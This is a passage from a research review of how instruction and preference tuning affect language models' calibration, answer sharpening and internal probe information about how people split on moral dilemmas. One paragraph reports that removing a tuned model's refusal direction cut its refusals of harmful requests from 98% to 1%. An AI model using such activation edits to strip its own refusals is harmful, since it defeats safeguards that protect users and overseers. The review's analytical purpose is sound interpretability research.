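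They then compared base and tuned models on five targets. Tuning raised the average distance from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral-7B and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen2.5-7B. However, it brought Llama much closer to the 70/30 target. The base models were not reliable either, and all three did badly on the two uneven five-way targets.

The OLMo-2 models allow a finer comparison because their developers released a copy after each stage of training.

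| OLMo-2 model | Average distance from target |
|---|---|
| Base | 0.236 |
| After supervised tuning | 0.321 |
| After DPO | 0.411 |
| After reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | 0.442 |

In OLMo-2, supervised tuning added 0.085 to the distance and DPO added 0.090, so over 40% of the increase came before any preference tuning. Mistral, whose developers describe its tuning as supervised only, also shows a large gap. Each OLMo-2 stage builds on the one before, so the table doesn't show what DPO alone would do to a base model.

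To test whether extra training of any kind could be the cause, Jang and colleagues looked at Qwen2.5-Coder, which continues the training of a Qwen base model on trillions of tokens that are not instructions. Its distance was 0.168, slightly lower than the base model's 0.203. They also added different amounts of the weight change from tuning to the base model, keeping the prompt the same. With OLMo-2's supervised tuning, the distance rose from 0.236 with none of the change to 0.317 with all of it and 0.410 with 125% of it. This is good evidence that supervised tuning itself causes sharpening, since neither the prompt nor a later training stage could explain the trend.

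Giving random answers on request is an unusual task that people also do badly, and a prompt about Ana's lie would not ask for it. The more relevant result is that tuning raised the probability of the most likely answer, from 0.40 to 0.55 in the OLMo-2 comparison and from 0.59 to 0.95 in Qwen2.5.

Jang and colleagues also tested GPT-4o on 100 questions from American opinion surveys. In one method, the model answered each question as 100 different people, with details such as age, income and party. In the other, it gave the whole distribution of answers in a single reply. The average distance from the real survey was 0.46 for the first method and 0.22 for the second. Using the details of real survey respondents did not improve the role-played answers. Dillion and colleagues found a gap of similar size for GPT-5 on moral scenarios, where stating proportions halved the distance.

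GPT-4o also answered very consistently when role-playing people. For 57% of the repeatedly tested pairs of person and question, it gave the same answer all 50 times. That is too little variation for a short list of traits, which describes thousands of people who disagree with one another, though it would be reasonable for one real person with firm views. Varying the order of the options and the wording of the question reduced the distance from 0.46 to 0.36.

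Even on the 25 questions whose distributions GPT-4o described worst, its role-played answers were further off than its descriptions (0.49 against 0.34). The survey test shows that a tuned model can state splits much more accurately than it reproduces them by sampling, but without a base model for comparison, it doesn't show whether tuning created the gap.

### All ten answers the same

*The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) attributes the loss of variety to DPO rather than supervised tuning. Liu asked models each factual question ten times and counted how often all ten answers were grouped together as similar. The rate was 1.0% of questions for the base version of Qwen3-14B and 28.5% for the tuned version. In another model, the rate rose from 0% to 1.5% after supervised tuning, then to 4.0% after DPO.

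The disagreement with Jang and colleagues may come partly from this measure, which barely changes until sharpening is extreme. If the probability of a model's favorite answer rises from 0.4 to 0.6, the chance of ten identical answers is still under 1%. That chance reaches 11% at a probability of 0.8 and 35% at 0.9. So when two stages sharpen a model by similar amounts, the later one can appear to have a much larger effect.

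Liu's measurements of token entropy avoid this problem, and they also suggest that DPO has the larger effect. Average entropy fell from 1.175 to 1.055 nats after supervised tuning and to 0.776 after DPO, so DPO accounted for about 70% of the drop. The size of the effect also depends on the training recipe. A Tülu 3 model that had gone through DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards gave ten answers that were all alike on only 0.5% of questions. It seems safest to conclude that both stages can sharpen answers and that their relative contributions vary between models. Liu's questions were about facts and mathematics, so the percentages don't directly measure the effect on moral verdicts.

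### Higher stated confidence, for better or worse

*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) compares stated confidence with token probabilities in 30 Llama, Mistral and Qwen models. The eight multiple-choice tasks included judging grammar, recognizing paraphrases and answering general knowledge questions, but none focused on moral judgment. The models rated their confidence from 0 to 10.

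The average calibration error of stated confidence was 0.191 for base models and 0.287 for tuned ones. Stated confidence was also slightly further from token probabilities in tuned models (0.271 against 0.241). But the average correlation between the two was 0.172 in tuned models and 0.118 in base models, a difference that was not statistically significant. Tuning thus seems to have raised stated confidence without much weakening its relationship to token probabilities, which was already weak in base models.

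The base models' prompts included two worked examples, while the tuned models' prompts had formatting instructions instead. Some of the difference in calibration may therefore come from the prompts.

Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, found a different pattern in three pairs of base and tuned models on three sets of multiple-choice questions. The calibration error of answer probabilities was higher in the tuned model in all nine comparisons. For Mistral-7B on general knowledge, it rose from 1.2 to 22.3 percentage points. But the calibration error of stated confidence was lower in the tuned model in six of the nine.

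The figures for Llama-3.1-8B, in percent, show how that can happen:

| Questions and model | Accuracy | Average stated confidence | Error of stated confidence | Error of answer probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School science, base | 82.2 | 49.2 | 33.0 | 8.0 |
| School science, tuned | 82.2 | 90.4 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| General knowledge, base | 64.1 | 48.2 | 16.6 | 0.5 |
| General knowledge, tuned | 68.4 | 91.8 | 23.7 | 5.9 |

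Tuning changed the model's stated confidence much more than its accuracy. After tuning, its stated confidence was about 90% on both sets of questions. This was an improvement on the easier science questions, where the base model was right far more often than its stated confidence suggested, but 90% was too high for the harder questions.

Contested moral cases resemble the harder questions in this respect. If someone read the model's stated confidence as the share of people who agree with it, 92% would overstate a 60% majority by 32 points, while the base model's 48% would understate it by 12. The base model would be closer only because its numbers are low, and it might also give 48% to a case on which everyone agrees.

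Zhang and colleagues' average deserves more weight as a general result because it covers five times as many models. But together, the two studies suggest that calibration error is a poor way to judge whether tuning damaged stated confidence. A more useful test would be whether tuned models still state lower confidence on dilemmas that divide people, which neither study had the human data to check.

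### Predicting what people answer

Three larger studies compare base and tuned models with human responses. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) collects over 90 tasks, many of which cover things that vary between people, such as survey answers and preferences between chatbot replies. A model receives a description of the task and several examples, often earlier answers from the same person, and predicts the next one.

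Tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons between a base model and its tuned version, and raised it in seven. On general capability tests with the same format, tuning helped more often than it hurt, so the tuned models had not simply lost the ability to learn from examples. Tuning also worsened calibration on the held-out multiple-choice tasks in all ten comparisons for Gemma and Qwen.

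Tuning changed Gemma-3-12B's confidence much more than its accuracy on the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and values. The model predicted individual people's answers with 42.1% accuracy before tuning and 40.4% after. But its average loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's real answer, rose from 1.50 to 4.10. This is equivalent to the typical probability of the real answer falling from 22% to under 2%. After tuning, the model was far more certain when it was wrong. Llama's loss rose much less, from 1.57 to 1.76. The survey includes some moral questions, such as whether divorce can be justified, but these scores combine all the questions in the task.

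Sorensen and colleagues also trained base models on tasks of this kind, with varied human answers as the targets. This training was supervised, like ordinary instruction tuning, but it lowered Gemma's loss on the survey to 1.36, below the base model's. The resulting models had the best calibration in nine of 15 comparisons on held-out tasks. They also report that the models' distributions often came closer to the target distributions in datasets not used for training. Supervised tuning can therefore preserve or even improve a model's ability to predict how people's answers vary. Ordinary instruction tuning harms that ability at least partly because it pairs each prompt with one approved response.

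### Consensus and disagreement

The second study, *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025), combined 20 datasets of human responses and compared 13 base models with their tuned versions to test whether the effect of tuning depends on how divided people are. Tuning raised scores by up to 40 points on questions where people mostly agreed. The benefit shrank as disagreement grew, and on the most divided questions the base models scored better. Tuning began to lower scores when the entropy of people's answers reached about 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. With two answers, that is a split of about 76/24, so Ana's lie would be among the questions where tuning lowers scores.

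Some of this pattern follows from the scoring. A score of 100 means a model's probabilities match the human split exactly, and 0 means they miss by as much as a 50/50 guess does on average in that dataset. Suppose that average miss is 0.25. A model that always says 50/50 then scores 60 on a 60/40 question and −80 on a 95/5 question. A model that always gives the majority answer 95% scores −40 on the first question and 100 on the second. Neither model distinguishes divisive questions from consensus ones, yet switching from the first model to the second looks helpful on consensus questions and harmful on divided ones. Base models often answer close to 50/50, and the best of them scored only 15.9 overall, not much better than an even guess.

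The comparison also mixes two signals, since Hu and colleagues read the base models' answer probabilities but asked the tuned models to state a distribution. They did this because the tuned models' answer probabilities were much worse than their stated distributions in every case they checked, and often far worse than giving every answer equal probability. The tuned models would have done much worse if both groups had been scored on answer probabilities, so the evidence that tuning damages answer probabilities is stronger than the main result suggests.

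Their scores for the OLMo-2 models show that preference tuning can affect stated splits differently:

| OLMo-2 size | Base (answer probability) | Supervised tuning (stated split) | DPO (stated split) | Final model (stated split) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 2.6 | −11.4 | −19.6 | −21.4 |
| 13 billion | 13.8 | −20.5 | 9.4 | 9.6 |
| 32 billion | 15.9 | 11.3 | 19.8 | 18.3 |

DPO made the smallest model's stated splits worse but improved those of the two larger models, by 30 points in one case. In Jang and colleagues' test, the same stage made OLMo-2's sampled answers less faithful. Preference tuning may therefore worsen one output signal while improving another, perhaps because it makes a larger model better at following unusual requests, such as giving percentages for a group. Hu and colleagues' statistical breakdown fits this explanation. They attribute a gain of 6.5 points to tuning's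 direct effect, which they think is probably better instruction-following, and a loss of 1.7 points to lower entropy.

They attribute the loss of entropy to the kind of KL divergence that reinforcement learning minimizes, which supposedly favors a single peak over covering all the answers. GX-Chen and colleagues dispute this explanation. Their objection is easy to see with only two possible answers, because a model can then put any probability on "acceptable" and so match the optimum exactly, whichever divergence it minimizes. If the resulting probability is too extreme, the cause is the optimum that the reward and β define.

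### How much of this evidence is moral

Moral Machine questions make up 515 of the 7,167 questions in SimBench's general population test, or about 7%. The best models did worse on moral dilemmas and risky choices than on ordinary survey questions. But the result about consensus and disagreement pools all the datasets, so it doesn't show whether tuning has the same effect on moral dilemmas.

The third study, *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026), covers about 26 million responses from 208,000 people in hundreds of psychology experiments, including the Moral Machine and a study of moral judgments about failing to act. The researchers measured how much probability each model gave to each participant's actual responses.

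Base models predicted people better than their tuned versions in almost every direct comparison. The average effect was 0.11 standard deviations for instruction tuning and 0.14 for training in reasoning, both below the 0.2 that is conventionally considered small. But the effect has grown in newer models. For Qwen's instruction-tuned models, it rose from 0.02 in the second generation to 0.13 in the third and 0.16 in version 3.5, while the base models kept improving. Binz and colleagues found the effect in every type of experiment, with the largest gaps in language and reasoning. A model fine-tuned on human choices in earlier experiments predicted people better than its base model, even on new tasks, which agrees with Sorensen and colleagues' result.

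Binz and colleagues also checked whether the tuned models were only too certain. If tuning had only made probabilities more extreme, each model's most likely answer would have stayed the same and matched the participant's choice as often as before tuning. In the experiments with a fixed set of choices, it matched less often. Tuning had therefore also changed some of the models' most likely answers, and rescaling the probabilities with a temperature can't reverse that.

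## Whether the information survives inside tuned models

A tuned model's answer probabilities can match people's answers poorly even if the model contains good information about those answers. For example, GPT-4o was much better at describing how opinions split than at reproducing the split in its sampled answers. The information a researcher can recover depends on the kind of damage tuning has done.

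Sharpening makes every answer probability more extreme but leaves the cases in the same order, so rescaled answer probabilities can work as well as a probe. In a misreading, the answer probabilities no longer put the cases in the right order, and rescaling can't fix this, but a probe can still recover the order from the activations. In a loss, neither the answer probabilities nor a probe can recover the order.

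"Loss" here means only that a linear probe can't find the information. A more powerful classifier might still infer it from the words of Ana's story.

### When dividing by a temperature is enough

A 60/40 preference is a gap of 0.405 between two logits. If tuning multiplies every gap by five, this one becomes 2.03 and the answer probabilities become 88/12. Dividing by a temperature of five restores the original 60/40. The same works for clearer cases:

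| Preference before tuning | Logit gap before | Logit gap after | Probability after tuning | After dividing by five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60/40 | 0.41 | 2.03 | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| 75/25 | 1.10 | 5.49 | 0.996 | 0.75 |
| 90/10 | 2.20 | 10.99 | 0.99998 | 0.90 |

Correcting for sharpening requires the logits, because a few dozen sampled answers are too few to distinguish a probability of 0.996 from one of 0.99998. When token probabilities are unavailable, sharpening can therefore be as bad as losing the information.

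A single temperature also fails if tuning stretches the gaps more on some topics than on others. Suppose tuning multiplies the gaps by five for family dilemmas and by two for medical ones. A family case at 60/40 rises to 88%, but a medical case at 70/30 rises only to 84%, so the more divisive case now looks clearer. No single temperature can restore the original order. A separate temperature for each topic could, but fitting them requires labelled cases from every topic. If tuning has changed the order within a topic, no temperature can restore it.

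Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022 that a model trained with RLHF seemed badly calibrated, but that a single temperature of 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three evaluations. This suggests that tuning had made the model's answer probabilities too extreme by a similar amount on each. They warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might do damage that a temperature can't repair. Their questions also had right answers, and training has changed a great deal since then, so this encouraging result may not hold for moral dilemmas or newer models.

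### Repairs that teach the model something new

A temperature is one number, so it can't add information about individual cases. If adjusting it repairs a model's probabilities, the information must already have been in the logits. Fine-tuning changes many weights and can add information the model lacked, so a successful repair by fine-tuning is much weaker evidence that the information survived.

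Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, tried both on four models tuned with RLHF or DPO. They argue that preference tuning makes a model favor one response too strongly, and that this carries over to multiple-choice questions. Their remedy, calibration-aware fine-tuning, trains the tuned model further on 3,000 questions with correct answers. The table gives the calibration error, in percentage points, on new questions from the same three sources and on a fourth set not used in the training.

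| Model | Same sources: tuned | Temperature | Fine-tuning | New set: tuned | Temperature | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 19.5 | 11.3 | 2.4 | 12.1 | 6.8 | 6.9 |
| Vicuna-7B | 14.2 | 6.0 | 3.8 | 8.5 | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 15.6 | 6.7 | 5.4 | 13.3 | 11.6 | 2.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 20.1 | 8.0 | 6.5 | 13.2 | 9.9 | 4.2 |

On questions from the same sources, temperature scaling removed more than half the error in three of the four models, so simple sharpening could explain much of the damage there. But the temperature fitted to OLMo-2 hardly helped on the new set, which is consistent with uneven stretching.

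Fine-tuning did better in most comparisons and raised accuracy by 1 to 9 points, which confirms that it changed more than the scale. A variant that also trained on the question text raised accuracy on the original sources much further, to 60–85%, but its calibration error there was higher in every model than after the simpler fine-tuning.

The result of using this method on moral dilemmas would depend on whether the labels were majority verdicts or individual respondents' answers. With either kind of label, the model might have learned the information from the new data rather than retained it from pretraining.

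A low calibration error also doesn't show that a model can tell cases apart. Xiao and colleagues point out that a model that always assigns 25% to each of four options can have an error of zero.

### Surviving information or flattening

This problem affects the most relevant repair study, which used survey opinions. In *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models to estimate how people answer survey questions, then fitted a regression that converts a model's estimated share for an answer into a corrected estimate of the human share. They scored the results from 0 to 100, where 100 is an exact match.

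On two datasets, one about science and health and the other about American public opinion, recalibration helped the copies of OLMo-2-7B saved after each stage of tuning much more than it helped the base model. It raised the final version's score from 59.8 to 85.1 on the science and health dataset and from 65.4 to 79.9 on the public opinion dataset, but hardly changed it on the World Values Survey (86.6 before and 86.5 after).

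The large gains could come from good information about opinion that the tuned models still held in a distorted form, or just from flattening their probabilities. Suppose people's majorities are spread evenly between 60% and 80%, and a tuned model gives 95/5 for every case. Its average error is 25 points. A regression would learn to turn 95 into 70 and 5 into 30, which cuts the error to 5 points. The prediction is now 70/30 for every case, which still doesn't show which cases are more divisive.

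Some of the scores suggest that the regressions gave nearly the same prediction whatever the model had answered. On the World Values Survey, with prompts that mentioned no demographic group, Kambhatla and colleagues report 15 recalibrated scores for five leading models and three ways of asking. Nine of them are exactly 80.3, although the same nine ranged from 46.5 to 75.3 before recalibration. For stated splits, Claude, Llama and Mistral also had identical recalibrated scores within each income group (82.2 for high, 80.2 for middle and 82.4 for low). Three models with different errors would be unlikely to match like this otherwise.

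That evidence comes from a different dataset than the one where OLMo-2 improved, so flattening is only a plausible explanation for its gains. The size of the gains can't confirm this explanation, because the tuned versions started lower and had more room to improve. A good test would be to rerun the regression after replacing the model's estimates for each question with its estimates for another question. If the scores improved just as much, the model's estimates contributed nothing to the original gains.

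The signal here was also a stated split, so even a clear result would be weak evidence of whether information survives in the tuned model's answer probabilities.

### Directions that survive tuning and directions that don't

Looking inside the models avoids some of these problems. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared base models with versions that had only supervised tuning and with fully tuned versions. They found a "truthfulness direction" by subtracting the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones. The statements were simple factual claims, such as which country a city is in.

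The direction that separates true from false statements changed little with tuning. A probe fitted to the base version of Llama-3.1-8B classified statements in the fully tuned version with 81% to 99% accuracy, depending on the dataset. Its accuracy was always within 4 percentage points of that of a probe fitted to the tuned version itself. Adding the base model's direction to the tuned model's activations switched the tuned model's answers between "true" and "false" about as effectively as adding the tuned model's own direction.

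The refusal direction, which the researchers computed in a similar way from harmful and harmless requests, changed much more. When they added the tuned model's own refusal direction to its activations, it refused all the harmless requests they tested, but when they added the base model's direction, it refused only 8%. Removing the tuned model's own direction cut its refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 1%, while removing the base model's direction cut them only to 95%.

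Du and colleagues also looked for the source of tuned models' higher confidence. They compared entropy neurons, which are units in the last layer that make a model's probabilities more or less extreme with little effect on their order, much as temperature does. The base and tuned models had mostly the same entropy neurons, with very similar properties, so these neurons can't explain the difference in confidence. The result isn't evidence against sharpening itself, because other changes in the weights could still stretch the logits.

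Moral information may not survive tuning as well as truthfulness does. Developers deliberately train a model on which requests are harmful and which behavior is acceptable, but they have little reason to change how it represents the location of a city. In that respect moral judgment is closer to refusal, whose direction changed with tuning.

Accuracy on clear statements is also a weak test of whether a probe ranks cases by how much people agree on them. Suppose people split 60/40 in favor of calling Ana's lie acceptable and 80/20 in favor of calling another lie acceptable. If tuning swapped the two cases' scores, both would still fall on the correct side of the boundary and the probe's accuracy would stay the same, even though it now ranked the more divisive case as the clearer one.

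### An answer that misreads the activations

*Represented but misread* provides good evidence that misreading happens, though on a task with right answers. Six pairs of base and tuned models judged whether German texts came from a person or an AI. The study measured how well a score separates the human and AI texts. The separation is given in standard deviations, where 0 is chance and a negative number means the order is reversed.

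On summaries of textbook chapters, probes separated the groups almost perfectly, with a median score of 3.70. The tuned models' own answers, given the same plain prompt as the base models, scored between −0.49 and 0.68. On newspaper articles, Qwen3-8B's answers scored −1.01 because it tended to rate human texts as more likely to be AI-written than AI texts. Adjusting the temperature can't correct this reversed order. Across all the texts, tuning lowered the answers' separation by 0.34 on average. Where copies from each stage were available, most of the drop came with supervised tuning rather than preference tuning.

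Tuning also sharpened the models' answers. Among texts of the same kind, the standard deviation of the log-odds was 0.21 to 0.53 in the base models and 0.61 to 2.89 in the tuned ones. Tuning also seems to have stretched the log-odds unevenly. When the prompt stated what share of the texts AI had written, five of the six tuned models reacted more strongly to that number than their base models did, relative to how much their answers differed between texts. A different wording removed this effect in one of the two affected models that were retested.

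Tuning can leave information intact in one part of the prompt and weaken it in another, so results depend heavily on where the probe is placed. At the tokens of the text itself, probes trained on the base models worked almost as well on the tuned models. At the last token of the prompt, where the model forms its answer, they lost 0.7 to 1.9 standard deviations of separation on average in the upper third of the network. New probes trained on the tuned models did better there, but in four of the six families they were still less accurate, on at least one set of texts, than probes trained and tested on the base model.

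To see where the change acts, the study moved activations between the base and supervised-tuned versions of two models. Halfway through the network, replacing the activations for the text had no effect on the answers, but replacing those for the question after it transferred the whole difference between the two versions. Tuning had mainly changed how the models use the text when processing the question. If moral judgments work the same way, a model could represent Ana's story much as it did before tuning and still reach a different verdict.

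Tuning sometimes makes a model's answers better reflect the information inside it. On negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", probes could identify the true ones almost perfectly in every model. Several base models' answers did not reflect that information, but their answers after tuning did.

A small amount of training data can also improve a model's answers on one kind of text and worsen them on another. The study fine-tuned a base model on ordinary instruction data mixed with about 2,000 correctly labelled news texts. The model's answers improved on newspaper articles and textbook summaries but became reversed on chat messages. Training on clear moral cases might improve how a model ranks other clear cases but worsen how it ranks contested ones.

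Simple classifiers that counted words did as well as the probes, so the surviving information was largely about wording.

### Probes moved from base models to tuned ones

The most direct test would be to train a probe on a base model to predict how people split on moral dilemmas, then apply it unchanged to the tuned version. No known study has done this for moral dilemmas or survey opinions. The closest work uses harmful requests and moral themes.

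Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, fitted probes to four base models to detect harmful requests. The training prompts included pairs with similar wording, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?" Applying the same probes to the activations of the instruction-tuned versions changed their AUROC by between −0.006 and +0.027. AUROC was preserved about equally well in versions trained on a stronger model's reasoning.

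The direction that separates the two kinds of request had still moved, by 17 to 34 degrees in the instruction-tuned models. A probe measures activations only along its own weights, so movement at right angles to those weights doesn't affect its scores. A large rotation therefore doesn't prove that a probe has stopped working. Even if the full rotation had affected the probe, a 30-degree turn would have left it with cos 30°, or 87%, of the available separation. New probes fitted to the instruction-tuned models did slightly better, by 0.010 to 0.027.

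This seems to conflict with the refusal result, since both studies compared harmful and harmless requests and included the base and tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B. The position of the measurement may explain the difference. Tsatsos averaged activations over the end of the request, without the chat format. Du and colleagues chose the layer and position that worked best for controlling refusals. A tuned model could detect harmful requests much as its base model does but use a new direction to determine how it responds.

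The harmful-request probes also show that a score can rank cases fairly well without being calibrated. On the base models, a threshold that caught 90% of the harmful requests in the original dataset caught only 19% to 34% of those in a second dataset. The probes still ranked the second dataset's requests better than chance (AUROC 0.67 to 0.84). A moral probe might therefore need recalibration for a new set of dilemmas even if tuning had done no damage.

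Yu and colleagues studied something closer to moral judgment. They compared seven pairs of base and tuned models and found directions for care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity in all the base models. The effect of tuning varied by model. In Llama-3.1-8B, tuning widened the gap between Reddit posts labelled with care and posts about ordinary social norms by 0.35 standard deviations. In Qwen2.5-7B, it narrowed the gap for all five themes, by 0.09 to 0.34 standard deviations. The gaps changed little in Llama-3.1-70B.

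The method may exaggerate the losses. The researchers measured each change at the layer where the base model separated the posts best. If tuning moved the best separation to another layer, the gap would shrink at the old one even though the model still held the information. They also computed new directions for each model, so the study doesn't show whether a base model's direction works on its tuned version.

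Their steering experiments suggest that tuning also changes how strongly these directions affect answers. Adding a moral direction to the activations moved answers to a moral questionnaire two to four times as much in the Qwen base models as in the tuned ones, but in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B the effect was larger after tuning. A probe could therefore still detect information about moral themes after tuning has changed how much that information influences the model's answers.

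Probes for moral reasoning do not transfer well between unrelated models. In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, probes for mixtures of ethical theories did 33% to 48% worse when moved between Llama and Qwen, and predicted no better than guessing the second model's average mixture every time. This is weak evidence about tuning, because a tuned model starts from its base model's weights, whereas Llama and Qwen learned their internal representations separately.

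### A test at every stage

A study of how tuning affects information about moral disagreement would need to measure probe scores, answer probabilities and stated confidence on the same dilemmas after each stage of training. OLMo-2-7B and Apertus 1.5 are both suitable. They go through DPO and reinforcement learning in opposite orders, so using both would help separate the effects of the two stages. To isolate preference tuning, researchers would also have to apply DPO directly to a base model themselves.

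The dilemmas should include both contested and clear cases, with about 100 respondents for each dilemma. With 400 test cases, a correlation of 0.50 between a signal and the human shares would have a 95% interval of about 0.42 to 0.57. The researchers should also calculate the correlation separately among cases with the same majority answer. Otherwise a signal could score well just by predicting the majority answer, for example by separating rescues from frauds.

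Every version of the model should get the same plain prompt, with the answer options in both orders. Base models may need worked examples before they can state their confidence, in which case the tuned versions should get the same examples. The probes should read both the tokens of the story and the last token of the prompt. At each position, the researchers need to fit one probe to the base model and reuse it unchanged, and also fit a new one at every stage.

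They would then compare each signal with the human shares before and after recalibration, using the same labelled cases for the outputs as for the probes. Recalibrating on some topics and testing on others would reveal uneven stretching. Suppose that every signal has a correlation of 0.50 with the human shares in the base model, and that a classifier which sees only the words reaches 0.20. The correlations after tuning would then point to different kinds of damage:

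| Answer probability | Base-trained probe | New probe | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Sharpening at most |
| 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Misreading |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.50 | Misreading, with the information now in a different direction |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | Loss of everything beyond the wording |

In the first row, the difference between the error before and after recalibration shows how much tuning sharpened the answer probabilities. If the average gap between the answer probability and the human share rises from 10 to 30 points after DPO, and temperature scaling brings it back to 10, DPO only made the probabilities more extreme. Stated confidence needs its own column because tuning can change it separately from the answer probability.

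If the results point to misreading, the researchers could confirm it by replacing the tuned model's activations for the question after Ana's story with the base model's. They would leave the activations for the story unchanged and see whether the answer probability moves back toward 0.60.
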